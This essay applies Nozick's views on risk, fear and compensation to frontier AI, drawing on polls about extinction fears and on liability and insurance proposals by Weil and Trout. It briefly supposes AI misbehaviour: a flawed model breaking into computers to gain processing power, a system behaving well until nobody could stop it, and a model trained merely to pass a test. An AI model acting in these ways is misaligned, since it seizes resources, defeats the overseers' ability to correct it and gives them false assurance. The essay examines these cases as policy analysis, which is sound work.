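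American attitudes to AI seem to depend on politics. Rutgers reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about this outcome rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

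Between 2023 and 2026, liberals probably changed their minds about whether AI might kill them, rather than becoming more afraid of dying. Fear of death is about as deep as a fear can be, but the belief that AI will cause it can change with the news or with a person's party.

### What Americans say they fear

In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30, found that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Concern has probably grown, but the totals, 46% and 73%, are not directly comparable because something can threaten human survival without ending the human race.

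Many people are also afraid of attacks. In a September 2025 survey of 2,000 adults for an advocacy group, published as Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 63% said AI could be used dangerously in the next few years and 17% said it could not. The question was leading, since it gave developing weapons of mass destruction and blackmailing users as examples, but the later Quinnipiac poll also suggests that misuse is the larger worry. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Still, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

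All these fears fit Nozick's argument, because killing or attacking people crosses their boundaries. Several other common worries don't fit it, though people may be right about them, because on Nozick's view nobody has a right to a particular job, to cheap electricity or to a world that changes slowly. A March 2026 survey found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that the survey sampled 1,397 adults and that 65% of them opposed an AI data center in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs. In a May 2026 survey described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 71% thought AI development was moving too fast.

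It is less clear whether the people who worry about extinction are afraid in the way that X was. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of the sample thought humanity could go extinct from AI and did not rank AI as an important issue. Someone with X's kind of fear would presumably rank it higher.

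News reports can make public fear of AI sound stronger than poll answers suggest. In September 2026 Politico published a poll of 2,064 US adults, 63% of whom thought AI could wipe out humanity, according to the Pakistani outlet Express News (2026). *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), in The Express Tribune, reported that about two-thirds warned of a "moderate risk". Landymore (2026) covered the same poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

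Public opinion is also unsettled. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence (reported in Android Central, 2025).

The surveys are good evidence that many Americans believe AI could kill them, but weaker evidence that they live in apprehension. The pollsters did not ask whether people would still be afraid if they were sure of compensation, which is how Nozick distinguished public wrongs from private ones. People would obviously still fear death, but they might not fear lesser harms, such as theft by an AI agent.

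### When the warning comes from the company

On page 68, Nozick considers a man who announces that he will commit a feared act whenever he likes. The man promises to compensate his victims and everyone his announcement frightens. Since he pays for the fear, the fear argument no longer seems to apply to him.

Nozick replied that almost nobody could afford this. He also thought people would worry about announcements they had not heard, though he admitted that this fear might be too slight to justify a ban. Finally, he suggested that the man might owe market compensation, which would be almost impossible to calculate afterwards because fear feels very different once it is over.

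Rabinowitz pointed out that the expense is only a practical obstacle. A very rich man could still buy his way out of the ban on assault, and Rabinowitz could not believe that Nozick wanted to allow this. The problem is more serious for AI because some of the companies are very rich. The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If 38% of them are very concerned about human survival, as in the September Quinnipiac poll, that is about 100 million people. Paying each of them $100 in compensation for their fear would cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford.

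Leaders of AI companies have made announcements that sound a little like the one in Nozick's example. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Landymore presents the Politico result as a sign that the public now believes such warnings.

The comparison fails on an important point, because Nozick's man decides whether to attack and could end the fear by withdrawing his threat. An AI executive who stopped talking about extinction would leave the danger unchanged. The executive also says he wants to prevent the disaster, and his warning may help others prevent it. If the law charged companies for the fear their warnings caused, they would stop warning anyone, and the public would be as badly informed as people whose neighbours take bribes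 to keep quiet about assaults.

The warnings are also about the whole industry, so no single executive causes most of the fear. An honest warning therefore doesn't wrong anyone. But the executives go on building the technology after warning people about it, and unlike Nozick's man, they don't offer to pay those they frighten. If a man tells his neighbours that his dog may kill someone and then lets it loose, his warning is evidence that he knew about the danger. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 cited the executives' warnings.

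### Does the fear argument prove too much?

Rothbard replied to Nozick in 1977. In a version later included in a book, available as Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, he argued that once fear of risky activities can justify force, "any tyranny becomes justified". He asked why the state should not lock up every teenager in a group with a high crime rate until they are old enough to be less dangerous, and "compensate" them with healthy food, playgrounds and training in a useful trade.

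A defender of Nozick can answer Rothbard that the fear argument is about acts. It gives a reason to punish people who commit assault, but being a teenager is not an act and crosses nobody's boundary. This answer works as long as the feared act is itself a boundary crossing. It is weaker if merely imposing a feared risk also counts as a crossing, since nervous people can find a risk in almost anything their neighbours do. The fear argument applies to AI developers only if imposing such a risk does count, so Rothbard's objection is stronger against prohibiting AI development than against banning assault.

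Rothbard, following the libertarian writer Roy Childs, also objected that fear is subjective and nobody can measure it. He made a similar point about compensation for a damaged painting, whose owner can exaggerate how attached he was to it. People could exaggerate their fear of AI in the same way, and they give up nothing by answering a pollster. This is a good reason not to set a price on fear from a survey, but it doesn't justify ignoring fear, because we can often tell that people are frightened without knowing exactly how much.

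Another of Rothbard's examples is an anarchist so horrified by the emergence of a state that no sum could compensate him. Some people feel something similar about a government with the power to decide who may train an AI model. If fear of developers can justify a ban, these people's fear of the government might seem to justify forbidding the ban. Nozick could reply that stopping someone from violating rights does not itself violate any. But this reply assumes that the developer is violating rights, which fear alone does not establish.

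Nozick asked whether the argument was "too utilitarian" (p. 69). If the general system causes the fear, it is hard to see why one person should lose the option of acting and paying compensation. He answered that we must consider the effects of *not* prohibiting an act as well as those of the act itself. This sounds very much like choosing the rule with the best overall results. Side constraints are supposed to stop us from doing that at an individual's expense. Warren sees in Nozick's book the seeds of his critics' later moves away from natural rights, including the philosopher Peter Singer's argument for utilitarianism.

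Rabinowitz thought Nozick did not need the argument from fear. He imagined that B beats A while A is asleep, then reports what he has done, offers generous compensation and sincerely promises never to do it again. A is not afraid before or after the beating. Surely A may still have B punished, so the right to punish assault can't depend on fear. Rothbard reached the same conclusion more directly, quoting Barnett's view that all violations of rights should be prohibited because "That's what *right* means."

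Rabinowitz still gave fear a smaller role. He thought it could explain why people bother to exercise their right to punish. He also thought it could explain why they would rarely sign away their protection against assault, since few benefits are worth losing the will to plan one's own life.

The best defense of Nozick keeps fear in this supporting role. An attacker has no right to hit people, so a law that doesn't let him hit them and pay compensation afterwards takes away nothing he was entitled to, and it doesn't sacrifice him for the general good. But a developer who trains a model on its own computers has a right to use its property, unless the danger to others removes that right. If the danger doesn't remove it, stopping the developer to calm other people is the kind of sacrifice that Nozick rejected.

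### If the fear is mistaken

President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on September 14, 2026, according to the Associated Press. If he is right, a ban on frontier AI would punish companies for other people's false beliefs.

Nozick's examples do not settle whether fear based on a false belief can justify prohibition, because X has heard a real threat. Suppose instead that X wrongly imagines that his neighbour plans to break his arm. He may not have his neighbour arrested, however terrified he is, because the neighbour has done nothing. If every fear were a ground for prohibition, a rumour could close a company, and its competitors would have a reason to start such rumours.

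However, if the neighbour caused the mistake by making threats as a joke, he has little ground for complaint when X takes him seriously. AI executives who exaggerated the danger to make their products seem powerful would be in a similar position. But a ban on frontier AI would also stop developers who never frightened anyone, and they could fairly object to being restricted because of their rivals' exaggerations.

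"Hoax" is too strong a word, since even the forecasters much more sceptical than Saeri and colleagues' experts put the chance of disaster above zero. People can have reason to worry without believing company executives.

A follower of Nozick should therefore count only fears that the evidence makes reasonable. Judging the evidence reopens the dispute about how likely the harm is. Widespread fear of a real danger strengthens the case for prohibition, because people are already suffering from the fear and nobody will compensate them for it. If the danger is not real, the proper remedy is to tell people so.

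In a footnote on page 76, Nozick asked whether someone who imposes a risk could hand out tranquillisers instead of paying compensation. He did not answer, but the question shows why fear cannot be the only objection to dangerous AI. If it were, an advertising campaign that calmed the public would remove the objection, even if the models were as dangerous as before.

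## What follows if no one could compensate for an AI catastrophe?

Nobody could compensate the people killed in an AI catastrophe, whether or not they had feared it. On pages 65 and 66, Nozick briefly considered injuries that no payment could make good. If the law allowed any act as long as whoever did it compensated the victims, acts that cause such injuries would "in effect" be "unallowed", because nobody could meet the condition. Nozick called the issue difficult and went on to discuss fear.

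His remark applies better to acts that are certain to cause such an injury than to acts that only risk one. Suppose a developer releases a model with a 1% chance of killing everyone, under a rule that it must compensate anyone it harms. If nobody dies, the developer owes nothing and has kept the rule. It breaks the rule only if everyone dies, and then nobody is left to claim compensation. To show that the release was wrong even if nobody died, a follower of Nozick has to say what the developer owes people for exposing them to the risk of death.

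### Selling a claim on one's own death

Nozick wrote that risks of death "present the hardest issues" (p. 77). He thought that if nothing can compensate the dead, the next best thing might be to pay everyone exposed to the risk while they are alive. He also considered making whoever causes a death pay the victim's estate. The victim can't benefit from that payment after he dies, but he can benefit earlier by selling the right to it to a company that buys many such rights.

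Suppose a chemical plant gives each of its 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, and its owner must pay $10 million for each death. Each neighbour's claim to that payment is worth at most $1,000 beforehand, and a company might offer to buy it for $900. The company would spend $9 million on all the claims and could expect to collect $10 million. Every neighbour would get $900 to spend, including any who later die. Nozick admitted that this would not fully compensate the dead, but he thought each person might find it "reasonably satisfactory" beforehand.

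The scheme works because the owner, the company and most of the neighbours outlive the accident. A claim that pays out only if everyone is dead is worthless, because its buyer could never collect. The developer could promise $10 billion for every death in an extinction and never have to pay. Making developers pay for deaths afterwards gives them a reason to avoid killing a thousand people, but no additional reason to avoid killing everyone.

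American law already has a small version of this gap. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, asked how a court should treat a request to shut down the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that a few people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. He pointed out that American tort law gives no damages for death itself. Relatives may recover for their own losses, and the estate may recover for the victim's pain before death. But someone who negligently and instantly kills a person with no family or loved ones will generally owe nothing. Johnson observed that, by this reasoning, the damages for a quick end of the world might be zero.

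Paying people in advance is more promising, since they are alive to receive the money. Nozick suggests that they could pool these payments for whoever is harmed, but this doesn't work for extinction because nobody would be left to manage the pool or draw on it. The payments can therefore be a price for taking the risk, but not compensation for the loss.

### How much would people have to receive?

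American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). Economists get figures like this from choices about small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000 more in wages, together they accept $10 million for one expected death.

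At that rate, compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be $10 per person, or $82 billion for 8.2 billion people, which a few of the largest companies could raise. Compensation for a 1% risk would be $100,000 per person, or $820 trillion in total. Jones notes that $100,000 is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States. The $820 trillion total is roughly seven times the world's annual output, so no developer could pay it. Even if someone handed out the money, there would not be enough goods to buy with it.

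Using an American figure for everyone is questionable. Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, points out that people in poor countries will pay less to avoid a risk because each dollar matters more to them, not because their lives matter less. Full compensation in Nozick's sense has the same problem, since a developer could pay a poor farmer much less than a rich lawyer for the same danger.

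For large risks, on the other hand, $10 million a life is too low. Broome explains that money is little use to someone who doesn't live to spend it, so the payment a person requires rises faster than her chance of dying. To see how much faster, suppose that money is worthless to the dead and that each additional dollar is worth as much to the living as the last. Let *V* be the value of a person's life to her in dollars, *p* her chance of dying and *M* the payment. She breaks even if

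(1 − *p*) × (*V* + *M*) = *V*,

which gives *M* = *pV* / (1 − *p*). With *V* at $10 million, the results are:

| Chance of death | *p* × $10 million | Payment she would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $10 | $10 |
| 1% | $100,000 | about $101,000 |
| 50% | $5 million | $10 million |
| 99% | $9.9 million | $990 million |

Real people would need more than this, because a second million dollars improves a life less than the first. If no amount of money could make someone's life more than twice as good, she would not accept a risk above 50% for any payment. It can therefore be possible to compensate people in advance for a small risk of a harm but not for a large risk of the same harm.

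Extinction also differs from the accidents the $10 million figure is based on. A miner who takes a dangerous job can leave his wages to his children. In an extinction his children would die too, so he may want far more than $10 to accept a one-in-a-million chance of it.

### Paying people who don't know they will die

In *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome (1978) raised a more basic objection to paying for the risk instead of the death. He imagined a government that wants to close the only treatment centre for a rare disease, which kills anyone who goes untreated. Only a government laboratory can diagnose the disease, and some results have not come back. People who knew they had it would refuse any sum as compensation for the closure. But while nobody knows who has it, the government can cheaply compensate everybody for the small chance that they do. Broome thought this unfairly exploited people's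 ignorance, especially if the government knew who had the disease and kept it secret.

This objection also applies to Nozick's market in claims. The neighbour who sells his claim for $900 and then dies would not have accepted that price if he had known he would die.

An AI catastrophe differs slightly from the example, because the government there knows that somebody will die, while a developer may honestly believe that nobody will. If the model is safe, everyone keeps the money and loses nothing. But knowing a probability is still, as Broome put it, "only a certain sort of ignorance", and if the model is in fact lethal, everybody who accepted the payment made a terrible bargain. Broome didn't think it mattered whether anyone could remove the ignorance. It probably should matter to a follower of Nozick, because a developer that offers people $10 to accept a one-in-a-million risk, while avoiding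 tests that might reveal a much larger one, gets their agreement by keeping them uninformed.

### Does "uncompensable" mean "forbidden"?

By Broome's reasoning, the fact that nobody could compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe wouldn't by itself show that nobody may risk causing one. If the people who gain from a project fully compensate those who lose, nobody is worse off. If they can't, we learn only that somebody will be worse off, which doesn't settle whether the project is wrong. Broome compared money to roses. No number of roses would compensate a person for a major loss, but we wouldn't conclude that every project that causes such a loss is wrong.

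His own reason for allowing some deadly projects was that they might spare millions of people great suffering. A follower of Nozick can't use that reason, because it weighs one person's death against other people's gains. But the follower also can't simply infer that a risk must be prohibited if no one could compensate for the harm, because that would forbid driving, mining and almost everything else that puts people at some risk of death.

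Treating the loss as infinite makes the problem worse. Johnson tried this with a formula that judges sometimes use in negligence cases, which multiplies the probability of a harm by its size to get the expected loss. The physicists who defended the collider had written that it posed "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The expected loss is zero if that means a probability of zero, but if it means one in a trillion, the expected loss is infinite and the collider must never run. The same reasoning would forbid training any AI model with the slightest chance of ending the world. It would also forbid banning the model if it had the slightest chance of saving the world from a plague.

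Finite values avoid this absurdity but can give very unstable answers. The judge Richard Posner estimated the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and calculated that an earlier accelerator on Long Island would produce a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the guess for yearly scientific benefits from $250 million to $350 million, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion. The figure of $820 trillion in compensation for a 1% AI risk is no more precise than Posner's estimate. It shows that no one could pay the compensation, but we couldn't use it to decide a close case.

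The argument from uncompensable harm therefore still depends on a threshold for how much risk of death people must tolerate, and Nozick could not supply one. Above that threshold, it matters a great deal that nobody can repair the harm. A developer that might wipe out people's savings could ask to go ahead on condition that it repaid them, but one that might kill everyone has nothing comparable to offer, so it must either get people's consent or stop.

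### The catastrophe exception

Someone might try to avoid the threshold by appealing to a question Nozick left open on page 30, whether people may violate side constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". If they may, a government could stop a dangerous AI project without showing that the developer was violating anyone's rights. But the exception could also excuse violating other people's rights by searching homes, censoring research and watching everyone who owns a powerful computer.

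In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) presents an argument against libertarianism that he found hard to answer, though he had long thought there were no very strong ones. He assumes that humanity could last another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years. That makes 100 trillion future lives, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

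Huemer then argued that advancing technology lets people do more at less cost, and that nearly anything powerful enough to do great good can also do great harm. He expected that a single person would eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply, that someone among eight billion people would want to, and that humanity would be gone the next day.

He considered three responses. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, but they may not know in advance which ones those are. People could build defences, but destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. Or everyone, including government officials, could live under constant surveillance so that others could step in if someone started to destroy the world. He left a fourth option blank for his readers to fill in.

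One reader replied that the state has historically been the best tool for destroying whole peoples, so it is itself an existential risk. Huemer agreed, but said this didn't explain what to do about the crazy individuals. Another reader suggested making manufacturers liable for what people do with their products, so that they would check their customers carefully. That could prevent some smaller disasters, but the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't deter a company from risking the end of the world, because no one would be left to sue.

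The case for total surveillance is weaker for frontier AI training than for the cheap weapons in the essay. Only a few companies can train these models, and training requires enormous data centers, so a government could restrict these companies without watching everyone else. This would change if training became cheap or if anyone could download a model that could design a deadly virus. Someone who fears a surveillance state therefore has a reason to favour restricting a few companies early.

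The greater danger for Nozick's theory is that the exception for catastrophic horrors could apply almost all the time. If a one-in-a-million chance of extinction qualifies because the expected loss is 100 million lives, governments will nearly always have an excuse to violate rights. Developers could use the same excuse, for example by claiming that they must release a risky model before a more reckless competitor releases a worse one. To keep side constraints meaningful, a follower of Nozick would have to limit the exception to disasters that are likely without the violation and that the violation would probably prevent. Nozick did not propose these limits.

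In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt is more hopeful about reconciling freedom with the long-term future. He argues that we may restrict some of present people's freedom to secure future people's, but that this probably won't require excessive sacrifices because the two largely go together. This is a reason to distrust permanent surveillance, which would burden future people too. Nozick would still object to treating freedom as something to maximise, since he rejected the same approach to rights.

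### Precaution as a different ground

A government might also restrict AI without claiming that developers wrong anyone. The precautionary principle holds that when an activity could cause serious and irreversible harm, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying preventive measures. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that this is a general principle of international law, and that it obliges states to regulate AI because AI could cause human extinction. They accept that experts disagree about the probability, but think a nonzero risk of immense harm is enough.

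Druzin and colleagues also appeal to the human right to life, which they take to oblige governments to protect people. Nozick recognised only negative rights, so he could not use a right to protection to justify force against a developer who has wronged nobody.

An advantage of precaution is that nobody has to calculate each person's share of the risk or find a victim. But if any risk above zero is enough to justify it, it is hard to know where to stop. Johnson warned that if judges halted every experiment they could not understand, anyone with a frivolous objection could stop scientific research. Precaution can also be a reason not to regulate, because a government that gained control over all advanced computing might never give it up.

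Some economists also use cost-benefit analysis to argue for large sacrifices to reduce the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who seeks to maximise everyone's welfare and finds that, under common assumptions about how people value consumption, the planner would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction. Even with the computer scientist Yann LeCun's estimate of the risk, among the lowest of any AI expert's, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. Jones calculates that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile in most of his scenarios, even if we ignore future generations. He points out that the United States gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

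These are good reasons for people to spend much more on AI safety. But on Nozick's view, the developers who create the danger should pay to reduce it. He would not let a planner take the money from taxpayers on the ground that doing so improves total welfare.

### The people who would die waiting

Stopping AI development could also lead to deaths. Jones reports finding in earlier work that if AI reduces mortality, it can be worth accepting a relatively large risk that it kills everyone.

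About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of these deaths, each year of delay would lose six million lives. If we count only the 8.2 billion people now alive, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 1,400 to save more lives than it lost. If we also count the 100 trillion future people in Huemer's essay, a reduction of 1 in 17 million would be enough. People who agree completely about the dangers of AI can therefore reach different conclusions about a pause if only some of them count possible future people.

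Nozick's theory treats the six million differently from people whom an AI system kills. Patients have no right to make anyone invent a cure for them, so a developer that chooses to stop work does not wrong them. If a government forces a developer to stop violating rights, the patients lose a benefit that nobody was entitled to provide in that way, just as a sick man has no claim to an organ taken from an unwilling donor. If the developer was not violating rights, the government wrongs both the developer and the patients who would have bought the treatment, so a mistaken ban could be a very serious wrong.

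This is harsher than Nozick's own discussion of risk, in which the value of trains might justify the danger to passers-by. If the benefits of trains count, it seems that the benefits of AI, such as a cure for cancer, should count too.

A side-constraint theory's most promising answer is to ask who gets the benefits. AI development would resemble Nozick's example of the visit to the dentist if it gave each person it endangered a better chance of a long life. Jones's model has a single representative person, who both bears the risk and receives the benefit. But in reality, an eighty-year-old with cancer might gladly accept a 1% chance of extinction for a good chance of a cure, while a healthy twenty-year-old might prefer to wait ten years for a safer system. Averaging their interests would hide the fact that the twenty-year-old is bearing a risk for the eighty-year-old's benefit.

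## May a developer impose risks it could not pay for?

The survivors of an AI disaster could claim compensation, but the developer might not have the money to pay them. On page 78, Nozick asked whether merely doing something risky without enough money or insurance to cover the possible damage violates people's rights. He did not answer directly.

A ban on imposing risks people could not pay for would punish some who hurt nobody. An uninsured driver who never has an accident crosses no one's boundary, but he would still be fined. Nozick doubted that a society with such a ban would fit the picture of a free society, because so many ordinary acts put others at some risk. But he also asked, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" If the uninsured driver cripples a cyclist and has no savings, the cyclist goes uncompensated.

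Nozick asked what people owe an epileptic if they forbid him to drive, even though he might have driven all his life without hurting anybody. That question leaves open why they may forbid him. The reason matters more for AI companies than for most drivers, because a developer that could not pay for a huge disaster also has less financial reason to prevent one.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they can't pay the damages they may owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this affects their behaviour. Someone with $30,000 loses everything whether a court orders him to pay $30,000 or $100,000, so he has no financial reason to prefer the smaller accident. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe.

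Let *x* be the amount a company spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, *L* the loss and *A* the company's assets. If we count everyone's losses, the best level of spending minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*.

But a company can't lose more than it has. If *A* is smaller than *L*, a company that is liable for all the harm it causes, and cares only about its average return, will minimise

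*x* + *p*(*x*) × *A*.

Suppose a developer's next model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and a $10 billion precaution would halve that chance. Expected harm would fall from $100 billion to $50 billion, so the precaution is worth five times its cost. But if the developer has only $1 trillion in assets, its expected liability falls from $10 billion to $5 billion. It would spend $10 billion to save $5 billion, so it does not take the precaution.

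Real developers may have much less than $1 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The same precaution would save developers of different sizes these amounts:

| Developer's assets | Expected liability without the precaution | Expected liability with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
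| $131 billion | $1.31 billion | $0.66 billion | $0.66 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $2 trillion | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |

Only a developer with more than $2 trillion would gain by taking the precaution. The table exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a disaster would also cost investors the value of the business, which may be far more than its cash. People who run AI companies presumably don't want to kill anyone either. But the table still shows how little the threat of a lawsuit adds to whatever other reasons they have to be careful.

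The law can also make a company judgment-proof, for example through caps on damages or the limited liability of corporations (Dari Mattiacci 2003). Even if a developer's shareholders own $5 trillion in other property, limited liability prevents victims from collecting any of it. Lenders accept this limit when they sign a contract with the company, but the victims of an AI accident never agreed to it, so a libertarian has reason to question why the law should protect shareholders against them.

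Even careful companies may not buy enough insurance to solve the problem. Shavell pointed out that if the person with $30,000 insures himself for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else, so he may sensibly decide not to insure.

### Charging for near misses

A first step is strict liability, which Rothbard favoured for injuries in general. American courts already apply it to a few activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite, and he thinks the law should treat frontier AI development the same way.

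Strict liability suits Nozick's theory, because a victim's boundary is in the same place whether or not the person who crossed it was careful. But it doesn't help when a developer can't pay, and Shavell found that in one respect it makes the judgment-proof problem worse. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing even if there is an accident. Suppose courts would count the $10 billion precaution as proper care. A developer with $1 trillion would break even by taking it, because it would escape its entire $10 billion of expected liability. Under strict liability, it would need $2 trillion to break even. The negligence rule therefore gives a stronger incentive to take care, provided that judges can tell what proper care is, which is hard with technology this new. But the negligence rule also leaves the victims of a careful developer without compensation.

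Weil's other proposal addresses developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe. In the magazine Noema, he imagines an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, the damages would be $10 trillion, as in the worked case. They would bankrupt the developer and exceed any insurance policy it could plausibly have, so it has no financial reason to care whether the disaster kills one million people or two. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk while they can still pay, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident exposes that risk.

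Suppose a flaw in a model leads it to break into other companies' computers to get more processing power. There is a 10% chance that it does $10 million of damage before the developer stops it, and a 1-in-10,000 chance that the same flaw leads to a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion. To make the developer bear this cost, a court would add $10 billion to the award for the smaller accident, since a 10% chance of paying $10 billion is an expected cost of $1 billion. The developer would then have a reason to fix the flaw before it caused any harm.

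In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, an online summary of his proposal, Weil says that current law greatly limits punitive damages and requires victims to prove negligence. He concedes in a discussion of the summary that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. To reduce this danger, he would base punitive damages on how closely the two risks are correlated. If a software patch would stop the break-ins without reducing the catastrophic risk, punitive damages for the break-ins should be small.

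The scheme also depends on small accidents happening. Weil admits that it would not work very well if key decision-makers expect near misses to be rare. If an AI system behaved well until nobody could stop it, no court would ever have the chance to punish its developer.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) objects that such large punitive damages may violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, and that accidents which reliably indicate a catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Trout also expects juries' estimates of that risk to vary wildly. If developers can't predict what juries will punish, they might benefit more from spending money on lawyers than on safety.

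Weil's idea resembles one that Nozick accepted, that offenders may have to pay more than compensation when some of them escape. A developer in effect escapes liability for a catastrophe it could never pay for, and punitive damages make up the difference. However, the developer could pay these damages for a catastrophe that never happens, whereas a thief who escapes has robbed someone. The damages would also go to the wrong people. The owners of the computers would receive $10 billion for $10 million of damage, and the billions of people whose lives the flaw endangered would receive nothing.

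### The nuclear model

By February 2026, Weil's proposal combined strict liability and punitive damages with a requirement that developers buy more insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). The most detailed precedent for compulsory insurance is nuclear power. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these by the amount of money lost, the kind of technical failure, or whether the event involved biological weapons or critical infrastructure.

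Under Trout's proposal, the developer would be strictly liable for such an event. Nobody else would be liable, so victims would not have to sue a long chain of suppliers and users. In return, the law would limit the total the developer could owe. The developer would have to carry insurance for that amount.

If an insurer could cover the whole $10 trillion in the worked case, it would charge at least $100 billion, or $50 billion if the developer took the precaution. The developer would then spend $10 billion on the precaution to save $50 billion on the premium. Insurance also helps with what economists call the winner's curse. If five companies estimate the danger of a new model and one gets a figure far too low, that company will probably build faster than the rest and lead the industry. If an outside insurer sets the price of the risk, the company has to pay a premium based on the insurer's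 estimate, even if its own is lower.

This works only if the insurer can see what the developer does. Shavell observed that an insurer can easily check whether a utility has installed a safety device, but may not be able to tell how well the utility trains its operators. If the insurer can't observe a company's behaviour, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. An insurer could check that an AI developer ran a certain test, but would find it harder to tell whether the developer had trained the model merely to pass it.

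Trout is optimistic because of how nuclear insurers behave. They have too few accidents to learn from, so they study how an accident could happen and send specialised engineers to inspect the plants. The industry's own mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs. AI inspectors may not be able to do as well. An engineer who examines a valve has a good idea of when it will fail, but researchers who examine an AI model often can't say how it will behave in a situation they haven't tested.

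The cap is the weakest part of the plan. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without one, and that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably lead developers to build less AI without taking more care. With a $200 billion cap, the expected payout in the worked case is $2 billion, so halving the risk saves $1 billion. With no special law, halving the risk would save a developer with $1 trillion $5 billion, so that developer has less reason to take the precaution under the capped plan.

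Trout answers complaints about liability caps by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so the law does better to set the cap well above what developers own and make them insure up to it. That was reasonable in 2024. But one developer now has $131 billion on hand, so a $200 billion cap is no longer far above what a developer could pay itself. The cap would have to rise with the industry's wealth.

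### Government insurance and bonds

Trout suggests that the government should insure developers against losses too large for any private insurer, and charge them a fee for every large training run. The United States has done something like this for nuclear plants, but it set each plant's fee in proportion to its maximum power output, so a careless operator paid the same as a careful one with a plant of the same size. Trout wants the fee for AI to depend on the risk.

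Developers know the most about the risk, but they have a reason to understate it. Trout would survey developers and a much larger number of independent experts, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Suppose 200 experts answer whether a model of a certain size is likely to cause a disaster, and predict what share of the others will say yes. They predict 10% on average, but 25% say yes. The method rewards those who said yes, because their answer was more common than predicted. In theory, an expert who thinks most of the others will be honest does best by being honest too. To stop a developer from lying to lower its fee, the government could ignore that developer's answers when calculating the fee.

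The fees would help to pay for safety research through a matching scheme that favours projects with many backers. Safety research helps every developer, so without matching each would be tempted to let the others pay for it. The government sums the square roots of the contributions, squares the sum and tops up the project to that amount. If a single developer gives $100 million, the project gets no top-up. If four developers give $25 million each, the government adds $300 million, for a total of $400 million.

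Trout acknowledges that the fee can also be seen as a tax on harmful side effects. A follower of Nozick would object that if the developer wrongs the people it endangers, the fee should go to them, and they might not choose to spend it on research. After a disaster, the government would have to compensate most of the victims with taxes from people who had nothing to do with the model. Trout replies that governments can't credibly refuse to help disaster victims, so taxpayers already carry the risk without receiving a fee. He also notes that in an existential catastrophe the government would be no more able to pay compensation than the developer.

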